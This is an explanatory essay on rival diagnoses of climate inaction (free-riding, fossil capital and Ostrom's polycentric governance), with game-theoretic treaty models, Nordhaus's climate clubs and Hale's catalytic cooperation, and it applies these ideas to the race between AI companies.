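# Tragedy of the Commons or Fossil Capital: What Climate Politics Teaches about the AI Race

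## What a diagnosis of climate inaction is, and why people arguing about AI look to it

Climate inaction is the failure of governments and companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions as fast as their own stated goals require. A diagnosis of climate inaction explains why that failure continues, who is responsible, and what would remedy it. Scholars and campaigners have put forward rival diagnoses for decades, and the choice between them matters in practice because a person who blames the lack of a binding treaty will work on different things from a person who blames oil companies. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the same diagnoses because they face a similar question about why companies and states keep building more capable systems at a speed that some of the builders themselves call dangerous.

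### Emissions, warming and the UN process

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. The owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal, the turbines and the wages, but not for the floods and droughts that the station's carbon dioxide makes more likely. The price of the electricity therefore leaves that damage out, and the station burns more coal than it would if the owner had to pay for it.

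Governments can deal with externalities inside their own borders, for example by taxing or closing a factory that fouls a river. Carbon dioxide is harder because it mixes through the whole atmosphere. Suppose that a tonne of it from a power station does 100 dollars of damage worldwide, only 2 dollars of which falls in the station's own country, and that avoiding the emission would cost the owner 20 dollars. The world would gain 80 dollars from the cut, but a government that counted only its own citizens would see a loss of 18 dollars and would not require it. The figures are invented, but the gap between the national and global sums is real, and it is why Bauer and Wagner, in *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition*, a commentary of June 2026, call climate change "the mother of all global externalities".

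The harm also builds up over time. Plants, soils and oceans take up roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year; much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, and some of it for many thousands of years. Warming therefore follows the total that people have emitted since industrialisation, and one year's emissions matter only as an addition to that total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so a single year adds a little under 0.02°C. (Methane behaves differently. It breaks down in about a decade, so its effect depends much more on recent emissions.)

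This has consequences that people used to ordinary pollution tend to miss. A country that holds its emissions steady keeps adding to warming at the same rate, and temperatures level off only when net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero. A tonne from a British mill in 1850 counts for about as much as a tonne from an Indian power station today, so any argument about fairness has to consider past emissions. *Our Mental Models of Climate Change*, a 2015 post on the blog Legal Planet by the environmental law professor Ted Parson, puts the delay between a cut and its effect on the climate at a few decades. Those who pay for a cut and those who benefit from it may therefore belong to different generations as well as different countries.

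Governments have negotiated over climate change through the United Nations. In 1992 they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to the aim of keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, though only for industrialised countries, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years, with no penalty for missing it. The shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The countries in the convention meet almost every year at a conference of the parties (COP). They have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so the COP decides by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no party formally objects and that a few determined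 states can hold it up.

The goal is still slipping out of reach. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, cite a recent UN report projecting that warming will pass 1.5°C and could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century. Missing technology can explain only part of this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuel. This is truer of electricity than of steel or aviation, but switching electricity alone to renewables would have allowed much deeper cuts than governments have made. The diagnoses disagree about what explains the rest.

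### The rival diagnoses

According to the *collective-action diagnosis*, climate inaction results from the incentives between countries. Each country pays the whole cost of its own emissions cuts but receives only a small share of the benefit. Each therefore does best by free-riding, or enjoying the cuts of others without contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The best-known statement of the idea is Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", his claim that individually rational use will ruin a resource open to all. Responsibility is spread across all states rather than resting with any one of them, and the remedy is an agreement that binds enough states and lets each check that the others comply.

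The *anti-capitalist diagnosis* is that the harm is rooted in private ownership, profit and the compulsion to accumulate capital. Andreas Malm uses the term "fossil capital" for accumulation that depends on burning fossil fuels. On this view, the owners of fossil fuel companies are responsible, along with the investors and politicians who protect them, and the remedy is to take energy and investment out of private hands, or at least put them under public control.

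According to the *polycentric diagnosis*, which draws on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the cause of climate inaction is waiting for one global solution. Governance is polycentric when many independent but interacting decision-making bodies, from city councils to groups of states, act at several scales. On this view, responsibility lies with authorities at every level that could act now but do not, and the remedy is for them to start, learn from one another and build trust as they go.

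A person can accept one part of a diagnosis and reject another. They might agree that countries free-ride but think no treaty will stop them, or blame oil companies for decades of delay but want a carbon tax rather than public ownership.

### Whether a diagnosis is true and whether believing it helps

The debate often confuses whether a diagnosis of climate inaction is true with whether believing it helps. A diagnosis is true if the cause it names keeps emissions high. Believing it can help or hinder, because it leads some people to act and others to give up, and affects who is willing to work with whom. The two questions need different evidence. To test whether the collective-action diagnosis is true, one would check whether governments hold back their own cuts for fear that others will free-ride. Judging whether it helps would require looking at the treaties and laws its believers got passed,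 and at those they chose not to pursue because of it.

Parson's post illustrates the difference between the two, because he makes a complaint of each kind. His complaint about usefulness is that opponents of climate policy had captured the language of collective action. Academic writers in the 1980s had used it to ask how severe a collective-action problem emissions pose, and they knew of milder versions in which a country can gain by cutting, depending on what others do. By 2015, when California was debating whether to write its emission targets for 2030 and 2050 into law, opponents were using the same language to argue that a single state's cuts were pointless because of China, which, Parson notes, had just announced a nationwide carbon market. They had turned a caution that everyone would eventually need to join into a claim that no one could begin until all were ready.

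His other complaint is that the collective-action diagnosis explains less than people assume. He observes that the few jurisdictions that led on cutting emissions showed no visible economic harm, and that the strongest opponents of climate policy fought other people's cuts as well as their own. A free-rider benefits from other people's cuts, so somebody who tries to stop them must have another motive, such as a coal or oil business to protect. The lack of visible harm is weaker evidence because, as Parson concedes, small costs would disappear in the ordinary ups and downs of an economy. He doesn't reject the diagnosis, but he thinks the delay in benefits and the power of a few groups with a lot to lose explain more. His account therefore gives more weight to distributive conflict, the struggle, usually within one country, between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose.

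One could accept either complaint and reject the other. Suppose free-riding is the main obstacle. The diagnosis would be true, but it could still paralyse governments, since each could cite it as a reason to wait. It could even help bring about what it describes, because a government that expects others to free-ride withholds its own cuts, which confirms its neighbours' suspicions. A false diagnosis, on the other hand, can prompt action. Suppose a campaign blames a handful of oil companies for all the world's emissions, when other suppliers would have met the same demand. The campaign would be wrong about the cause, yet it might unite farmers, students and trade unions who agree on little else, and their coalition might win laws that a more accurate account would not have inspired.

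A false diagnosis can be useful only up to a point. A movement that wins public ownership of an oil company has not cut emissions if the state then pumps as much oil as the company did under private ownership. How useful a diagnosis is also depends on who believes it. Free-riding gives a treaty negotiator a reason to design better monitoring, but a lobbyist fighting a state law can use it to argue for doing nothing.

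### The same dispute about AI

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable AI first, with some loss of safety. Many people inside the companies explain it as a coordination failure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes each company and each country as under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Two months later, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" makes the risks worse. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic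 countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including legal limits on speed. Amodei still rejected a full stop, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build more capable AI first.

Others blame capitalism. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's claim that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". On this view, companies choose to keep retraining ever larger models because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it. The essay proposes taxes, antitrust enforcement and publicly built models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and rejects slowing AI down as a goal. It opposes the concentration of power and profit,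 whereas Amodei worries first that people will lose control of the systems. The two sides therefore disagree about which harm needs explaining as well as what causes it. This makes the AI dispute messier than the climate one, where nearly everyone in the argument wants lower emissions.

The two explanations also overlap. In the newsletter Unpopular Front, John Ganz discusses an economics paper on automation in which each firm keeps all the savings from replacing its workers but bears only a fraction of the resulting fall in consumer spending. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. The economists call this an externality and propose a tax. Ganz sees it as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition in conventional language, and he wants social control of investment. He is writing about jobs rather than safety, but his disagreement with the economists shows that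 people can accept the same mechanism and propose different remedies.

Both camps cite climate politics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as a coordination problem whose failures AI governance can avoid and some of whose successes it can copy. Its model of success is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. In that case the science was clear, substitutes existed, and poorer countries received money and technology. The paper adds that AI moves faster and involves more diverse actors. The claim about actors is doubtful, because almost every household and firm emits carbon dioxide, while only a few companies train frontier models.

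In The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* (June 2026), a climate reporter called AI companies' proposals for their own regulation "eerily familiar". According to the article, large oil companies declared their support for a global agreement before the Paris conference, and many backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. They also kept lobbying against actual laws they disliked. *Could AI Fix Climate Change?*, published in Jacobin in October 2026, went further and argued that AI could help the climate only under public control.

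Some writers combine several diagnoses. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* blames climate inaction on economic structures and vested interests that put profit first, describes AI as full of collective-action problems, and recommends Ostrom's polycentric governance. The blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?* calls AI safety a global coordination problem and, in the next sentence, traces the threat to big corporations and their commercial interests. A piece in the magazine Eureka Street blames both climate change and AI risk on Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competitive pressures that lead everyone to an outcome nobody wants. These combinations can be consistent, since profit-seeking firms can be caught in a collective-action problem, but they leave open who should do what first.

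Much of the writing that mentions AI and climate together isn't about why either problem persists. Bauer and Wagner compare the investment and job losses that the AI and climate transitions bring. Hattiangadi and colleagues think that fears of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis and that the real threat from the AI race is its electricity use. They expect this to reach 3 percent of the global total by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. If they are right, the race is more a part of the climate problem than an analogue of it.

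Others doubt that the causes are comparable at all. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work), argues that countries build climate cooperation through decades of small, reversible decisions, whereas in the bleakest models of the AI race, the winner wins permanently. The New Republic points to differences that may make AI easier to govern. Unlike oil executives, the heads of AI companies have warned loudly about their own products, and the world does not yet depend on language models as it does on oil and gas. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut off oil and gas and caused severe economic damage, whereas almost everyone can remember life before chatbots.

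## The tragedy of the commons and the free-rider argument

The best-known image in the collective-action diagnosis comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay in *Science* in which the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people could not go on having as many children as they liked. The reasoning in its most famous passage also applies to states emitting greenhouse gases, and economists have since worked out in some detail what kind of treaty could overcome the problem.

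### Hardin's essay

Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". His example, taken from an 1833 pamphlet, is a pasture open to everyone. Each herdsman considers whether to add one more animal to his herd. He will keep the whole price of the animal but bear only a small fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, which all the herdsmen share. He adds the animal, and later another. The other herdsmen reason in the same way, and the herds grow until the grass is gone.

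Pollution follows the same logic, except that people add something to the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin thought dividing a pasture into private plots could save the grass, but nobody can fence the air. He even wrote that private property "favors pollution", because an owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream tends to think he has a natural right to muddy the water. He wanted laws and taxes to limit air and water pollution.

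Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. He argued that people who responded to them would have fewer children than people who ignored them, and that over the generations the second group would take over. His alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His example was the law against bank robbery, which nobody would replace with an appeal to the robber's sense of responsibility. Hardin wanted to apply this principle of ordinary democratic law to reproduction, and he attacked the United Nations for holding that each family should decide its own size. In 1974, in an article on "lifeboat ethics", he argued against food aid to poor countries and against immigration from them.

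Most climate economists keep the herdsman's arithmetic and drop Hardin's population policy. This is consistent, since the arithmetic requires only that one person gets the gain and many share the loss. In a critique from the left, the World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy* points out that the cattle in Hardin's story are private property, so private ownership may be as much to blame as the shared pasture. If the herdsmen also owned the herd together, the same group would gain from an extra animal and lose the grass. This is a fair point about a village, but it is harder to extend to countries, because a publicly owned power station still sends most of its climate damage abroad.

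Hardin also used the word "commons" for an open-access pasture, but many commons are not open access. Stavins (2011) separates open access, where nobody can keep anyone out, from common property, which a group holds and can close to outsiders. Villages with common property have often limited their own grazing, as Elinor Ostrom later documented.

### What kind of good the atmosphere is

Economists call a good *excludable* if its owner can keep others from using it, and *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others. A *public good* is neither. When the ozone layer recovers, for example, it protects everyone, and one person's protection doesn't reduce anyone else's. A *common-pool resource*, such as an ocean fishery, is rival but hard to exclude people from. Boats are difficult to keep out, and each fish one boat catches leaves fewer for the rest. A *public bad* is the harmful counterpart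 of a public good. The economist David Pearce defines a global public bad as a loss of well-being that people and nations cause and that no single country can avoid, or only with great difficulty.

The atmosphere fits more than one of these descriptions, depending on what people do with it. It is a common-pool resource when people use it to dump carbon dioxide, because each tonne leaves less room for others if warming is to stay below a given level. Without such a limit there would be no rivalry, since the air can hold far more carbon dioxide than anyone wants in it. Cutting emissions provides a public good, and warming is a public bad. *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) uses two of these descriptions in one model. Compared with holding emissions steady, a country that cuts them contributes to a public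 good, and one that raises them depletes a common pool.

Describing emissions cuts as a public good leads people to argue about who should pay for them, whereas describing the atmosphere as a common pool leads them to argue about who gets the remaining space for emissions, which is worth a great deal of money. *The Atmosphere as a Global Commons*, a discussion paper from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, notes that limiting emissions lowers the value of coal, oil and gas reserves and creates a new "climate rent", an income for whoever holds the right to emit.

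A common-pool resource is not necessarily open access, though textbooks blur the distinction. Lumen Learning's course material, for instance, gives "open-access resource" as another name for a common-pool resource. A fishery is a common-pool resource whatever the law says, but people can end open access to it by creating and enforcing rights. Pearce describes environmental treaties as attempts to turn open access into common property.

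### The argument in premises, with ten countries

Applied to climate change, the free-rider argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States decide how much to cut, and each pursues its own national interest.
2. Each state pays for its own cuts.
3. Every state shares the benefit of each cut, whether or not it makes any itself.
4. No authority above the states can compel them to cut.
5. Therefore, states cut less than would be best for all of them.

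Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each can cut its emissions or not. Cutting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. If only nine cut, the tenth receives 9 and pays nothing. A country that cuts alone receives 1 and pays 3.5, for a net loss of 2.5.

| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
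|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

In every row, not cutting is better by 2.5. So nobody cuts and everybody gets 0, although everybody could have had 6.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Real countries can also choose how much to cut, and some cuts are cheap enough to be worth making alone. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by the country's share of the world economy. The right price would equal the full damage, so ten equal countries would each set a tenth of the right price. With countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12 percent. Under the free-rider argument, we should therefore expect weak climate policy rather than none, so finding a country that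 has cut its emissions is not enough to refute the argument.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise treats each state as a single actor with a single interest. Nordhaus openly assumes that countries maximise their national economic welfare and leaves out "partisan, ideological, myopic" behaviour. But a government may refuse an emissions cut that would benefit its country because the cut would ruin a coal region or an oil company with allies in parliament. Parson's complaint about concentrated opponents is an objection of this kind, and political scientists have since tested it against the free-riding account. If the objection is right, it weakens the free-rider argument more than the other three do, because changing what countries stand to gain from one another would not remove the main obstacle.

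Brumme and Rübbelke challenge the second premise by stressing that emissions cuts often bring local benefits. Burning less coal means cleaner air and better health, which people notice within years in the places that made the cuts. In the ten-country example, a local benefit worth more than 2.5 would make cutting the better choice whatever the other nine did. But a power station can filter out soot and sulphur and still emit carbon dioxide, so a country that only wanted clean air might not need to cut carbon at all. Even where local benefits do justify cutting, they may justify only the first half of a country's cuts.

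The third premise is usually taken to mean that each cut brings everyone the same small benefit, however many others are cutting. Brumme and Rübbelke review two other possibilities. In a game of chicken, a large country or group of countries gains enough from its own cuts to act alone, and it would be catastrophic if nobody acted, so each side tries to make the other go first. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, cuts achieve nothing until enough countries join in, after which each gains by doing its part. Countries in a stag hunt need to trust one another but don't need to threaten anyone. Physics gives some support to the prisoner's dilemma, because every tonne avoided reduces warming a little. A stag hunt would fit better if there were a known threshold that countries could avoid crossing only by acting together.

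On the fourth premise, states keep many promises without a world government. Nordhaus himself counts over 200,000 treaties and related actions on the UN's register. Countries also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can respond to free-riding by free-riding in turn. Game theorists have proved that if players are patient enough, such threats can in principle sustain cooperation among any number of them. The economist Scott Barrett set out to show why that result is less hopeful than it seems.

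### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the treaty must enforce itself. No country should be able to gain by leaving, and the others must be willing to carry out the threat that keeps it in. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little better than no treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reached a similar result with simpler mathematics, which works with the ten countries above.

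Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose what is best for them as a group, while each country outside chooses for itself and does not cut. If all *k* signatories cut, each gets *k* − 3.5. Three signatories would get −0.5 each, so they would agree not to cut. Four would get 0.5 each, so they cut.

A coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three no longer gain from cutting and stop, so the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. A coalition of five is unstable because if one member leaves, the remaining four still gain from cutting and continue, so the leaver gets 4 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no fifth country would join a coalition of four. The world gains 26 from the four cuts, compared with 65 if all ten countries cut, and each of the six outsiders gets eight times as much as a member.

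Barrett assumed here that countries keep every treaty they sign, yet the treaty still fails to grow. He therefore sees the difficulty as getting countries to join, more than catching those that cheat.

He got the same number when he let the countries play year after year. Suppose all ten have agreed to cut and one cheats for a year. A proportionate punishment would have the other nine stop cutting the next year while the cheat resumes cutting. Each of the nine would then get 1, but would get 6.5 if they forgave the cheat. They would rather forgive, and the cheat knows it, so the threat is not credible. In a world of only four countries, the threat would be credible, because the three punishers would each get 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving.

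More generally, the number of countries in a stable treaty is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country. So more countries sign when there is less to gain from cooperating. If a cut cost 9.5, all ten countries would sign and stay, but together they would gain only 5. If it cost 1.5, only two would sign, and the world would gain 17 instead of the 85 it would gain if all ten made cuts.

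Barrett applied this to the Montreal Protocol, which diplomats were recommending as a model for the climate talks at Kyoto. He argued that rich countries gained so much from banning ozone-destroying chemicals, relative to the cost, that each would have banned them alone. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries that stayed out, so it restricted trade with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty.

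Real treaties are often much larger than these models predict. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that in the standard model, where countries choose how deeply to cut emissions, at most three take part, however costly the cuts or the damage. Yet almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement. This may be because large treaties ask for little, or because the standard model leaves something out. Harstad adds investment in clean technology and lets members choose how long a treaty lasts. Countries invest less when new negotiations are near, because a country that has already invested can expect a stricter target. If one member leaves, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. They then invest less and emit more, which harms the country that left. This makes leaving less attractive, so larger coalitions can hold.

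Payments can have a similar effect. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, find that a club can have at most three members without transfers between countries, but can include half of all countries when members pay non-members. The exact size of a stable coalition therefore depends on the model's assumptions, and neither "three" nor "four" is a law of politics. In all the models, something has to make membership worth more than staying outside.

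### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a tariff for that purpose. His climate club is a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price, say 25 dollars per tonne. Each country may reach that price through a tax or tradable permits. Members charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, but no penalty on trade with one another.

In the ten-country example, a country outside a club of nine gets 9 and would get 6.5 by joining. If the club's tariffs cost it 3 in lost trade, it gets only 6 outside and does better to join. The tariff also avoids the weakness of the punishments Barrett studied, in which countries retaliate by abandoning cuts that benefit themselves. A small tariff can make the country that imposes it richer, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers and so pay part of the tax. Members would then have a selfish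 reason to carry out the threat.

Nordhaus calculates what the United States would gain or lose by joining the club if the carbon price were 25 dollars and all other high-income countries were already members. Without a tariff, it would gain 7.0 billion dollars a year by staying out and lose 1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose 8.6 billion by staying out and gain 35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change, 36.7 billion, is what the United States would earn from its own tariffs on countries still outside; the other 15.6 billion comes from the tariffs it would avoid by joining. The United States would thus join mainly for a reward that other countries pay for and that would disappear once every country had joined.

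To see whether such a club would hold together, Nordhaus built a model of 15 countries and regions. He combined four carbon prices (12.5, 25, 50 and 100 dollars per tonne) with eleven tariffs from 0 to 10 percent, making 44 versions of the club. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. Even when he started the model with a coalition of the industrialised countries that had taken on Kyoto targets, it always fell apart without a tariff. At 12.5 and 25 dollars, tariffs of 2 or 3 percent brought in nearly every region. At 50 dollars, a 5 percent tariff secured over 90 percent of the possible gains. At 100 dollars, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, and with mid-range tariffs the average global carbon price was lower than in the 50-dollar club. A higher carbon price makes joining much more expensive but does not raise the penalty for staying out.

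That ceiling matters because emissions have to fall so far. Nordhaus estimates that if every region took part, a price of 50 dollars would lower emissions by 36 percent and a price of 100 dollars by 72 percent. Even the larger cut falls well short of net zero, and he accepts that going further would need cheaper technology. His figures are for the 2011 economy, so cheaper renewables may have raised the ceiling since. He returned to the subject in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), which looks at clubs over several periods rather than one.

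Nordhaus deliberately applies the tariff to all goods from countries outside the club. Most earlier proposals would have charged imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, an approach the European Union has since adopted. Nordhaus thought this too weak to persuade countries to join. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A tariff on all goods gives countries a much stronger reason to join, but its effects are uneven. Canada joined in 88 percent of the modelled versions with a tariff, India in 53 percent and South Africa, with its carbon-heavy economy, in 45 percent. South Africa was also one of the few regions that often ended up worse off than with no club. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until they reached middle income, and he concedes that treating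 all the others alike raises a question of justice.

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs. He wants governments to amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. But under the fourth premise no one can make a state accept such an amendment, and the states most likely to refuse are those the tariffs would hit. In 2015 he presented the club as an extended example rather than a specific proposal, and warned of the danger to the world trading system. In his 2020 Foreign Affairs article, *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords*, he urged states to replace the voluntary model of Kyoto and Paris with one that changed their incentives.

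## Polycentric governance as a third diagnosis

According to the polycentric diagnosis, emissions pose a collective-action problem, but waiting for one global solution is a mistake. This view is based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. She spent decades studying herders, farmers and fishers who, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, met and agreed on how much they could take from a shared resource. Their agreements sometimes lasted for centuries.

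### Open access and managed commons

Hardin's "pasture open to all" was a case of open access, which Ostrom distinguished from common property. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she separates five rights people can hold over a resource: to enter it, harvest from it, manage it, keep others out, and sell or lease any of these rights. Hardin's herdsmen have only the first two. The users of many long-lived commons had the first four but could not sell. Scholars who equated property with the right to sell therefore concluded that these people had no property, and that only private owners or the state could save the resource.

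Thirty years after his original essay, Hardin (1998) wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". A managed commons might work or fail, he said, and only an unmanaged one was sure to end in ruin. But he still described management as either socialism or private enterprise, which fits poorly with villagers who own a pasture together and write the rules themselves.

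Such villagers are hard to explain with the free-rider argument. Writing and enforcing rules takes effort and benefits everyone, so by that argument each villager should leave the work to the others. In laboratory experiments, people who decide anonymously and cannot talk overuse a shared resource, much as Hardin would expect, but people who can talk face to face do much better. Ostrom concluded that many people will cooperate as long as they believe most others are doing so, and that good institutions give them reason to believe this.

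### The eight principles in a Swiss village

For *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied irrigation systems, forests and pastures whose users had governed them for at least a century, and compared them with others that had failed. She had hoped to find specific rules that the successful ones shared, but the rules differed from place to place. What they had in common was more general, and she summed it up in eight design principles:

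1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
2. Rules on use suit local conditions, and people's contributions are in line with what they take.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
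6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, local bodies sit within wider ones that handle what the local ones cannot.

Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, shows how most of these work together. In 1483 its residents formed an association to regulate their summer pastures, forests and wasteland. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture. Under a rule of 1517, no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. A farmer therefore needed the hay for another cow before he could graze it, and could not add animals at his neighbours' expense as Hardin's herdsman does. Owners also owed labour on paths, huts and pastures, usually in proportion to the cattle they sent.

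All citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to elect officials. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the quota and keeps half the fine, which gives him a reason to check. Checking is easy because the herdsmen already count each family's cows to work out its share of the cheese. The canton and the federal government accept the arrangement. When the anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel in the 1970s, he found the winter rule still in force.

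Other cases show more clearly how penalties and disputes work. In some Japanese villages, mounted patrols demanded cash and sake from people they caught in a closed forest, and the worst offenders risked banishment. Ostrom thought even a trivial fine was useful, because the offender learned that somebody had noticed and everyone else learned that the patrols were doing their job. In Valencia, the elected heads of seven irrigation canals meet every Thursday outside the cathedral to hear complaints about water, and they rule on the spot, without lawyers.

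Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative", and she had picked the successful cases because they had endured. Her student Michael Cox later coded 33 studies by other scholars and found that 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly, while only one strongly contradicted them. The studies also raised problems. African herders, for example, often share land whose boundaries shift with the rain. And, as Ostrom acknowledged, the rules tend to serve a local elite when it makes most of the decisions.

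### Ostrom's case against waiting for a treaty

Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a World Bank background paper, argued that governments, firms and households should not wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions. She took the word "polycentric" from research on American cities. In the 1950s, critics had called the many overlapping governments of metropolitan areas chaotic. Her husband, Vincent Ostrom, and two colleagues replied in 1961 that such a system might serve residents well. Decades of research on policing and other services then found that small and medium-sized units were useful as well as large ones. She suspected that people who wanted a single global climate policy were repeating the critics' mistake.

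She pointed out that negotiators had already failed for decades while emissions grew. Even a successful treaty would depend on millions of people and firms changing their behaviour, and they would look for ways round it if they thought others were cheating. Large authorities also make large mistakes. Fishers in Newfoundland warned in the late 1980s that the cod were about to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model until the stock collapsed in 1992 and the government had to stop the fishing. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could pay for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Buyers spent more than 4.7 billion euros on credits for destroying one industrial gas, HFC-23, which manufacturers could have destroyed for about 100 million. Some manufacturers made more of the gas to be paid for destroying it.

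Ostrom expected local action to supply some of what the treaty talks lacked, including a reason to act now. A household that insulates its home saves money, and a city that burns less fuel has cleaner air. She cited a study of 51 American metropolitan areas that had cut fine-particle pollution by a third between 1979 and 2000, which added about a third of a year to average life expectancy. But a city can often get clean air without giving up fossil fuels, as with the soot filters discussed earlier.

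Another was trust. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, Ostrom and two colleagues found that regular monitoring by the group was associated with better forest conditions, regardless of the group's social ties, dependence on the forest or formal organisation. She thought people could check on one another more easily in a town than across the world. An electricity company in Sacramento tried something similar by showing 35,000 customers how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Those customers cut their use by 2 percent more than customers who got ordinary bills, which is a real effect but very small compared with the cuts needed to address climate change.

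Finally, she wanted cities and states to experiment with different policies and measure the results, so that others could copy what worked. This argument holds even if each local cut in emissions is small, provided that someone collects comparable data and others use it.

Ostrom said she did not think local action could replace global policy. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, describes how the lack of progress in the global talks led other scholars to take up her polycentric approach. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* goes further and lists six advantages that polycentric systems have over national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre.

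### Catalytic cooperation

Ostrom left open how an emissions cut in one place would lead to cuts elsewhere. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) offers an answer. Hale thinks the main barrier is often the lack of any incentive to begin, rather than the fear that others will free-ride. In his model, unlike in the standard account, cutting emissions can bring private benefits as well as global ones, countries differ widely in what they gain and pay, and early cuts make later ones cheaper or more attractive.

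In the ten-country example from the previous section, a cut cost 3.5 and brought every country a benefit of 1. Now suppose that cutting also brings a private benefit of 3 to two countries, 2 to another two, 1 to another two and nothing to the other four. Suppose too that every two cuts lower the cost of later cuts by 1, until it reaches 0.5.

| Cuts already made | Cost of a cut | Countries that now gain by cutting |
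|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | The two with a private benefit of 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | The two with a private benefit of 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | The two with a private benefit of 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | The four with no private benefit |

All ten end up cutting, without a treaty or a tariff. But if the two countries with a private benefit of 2 had no such benefit, the chain would stop after two cuts, because the next most willing countries would gain 2 from a cut that still cost 2.5. Hale therefore wants many participants, including cities and companies, because a larger and more varied group is less likely to have a gap that stops the chain.

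Wind power is his best evidence. California led the world in installing turbines in the 1980s and bought many of them from Danish manufacturers, who then interested their own government in the technology. Germany followed in the 1990s, and its large market helped Chinese producers grow. Between 1970 and 2000, California, Denmark and Germany spent about 3.6 billion dollars on wind research and subsidies, while the cost of wind power fell by 85 percent. Texas and China, neither known for green politics, later installed more wind power than the pioneers.

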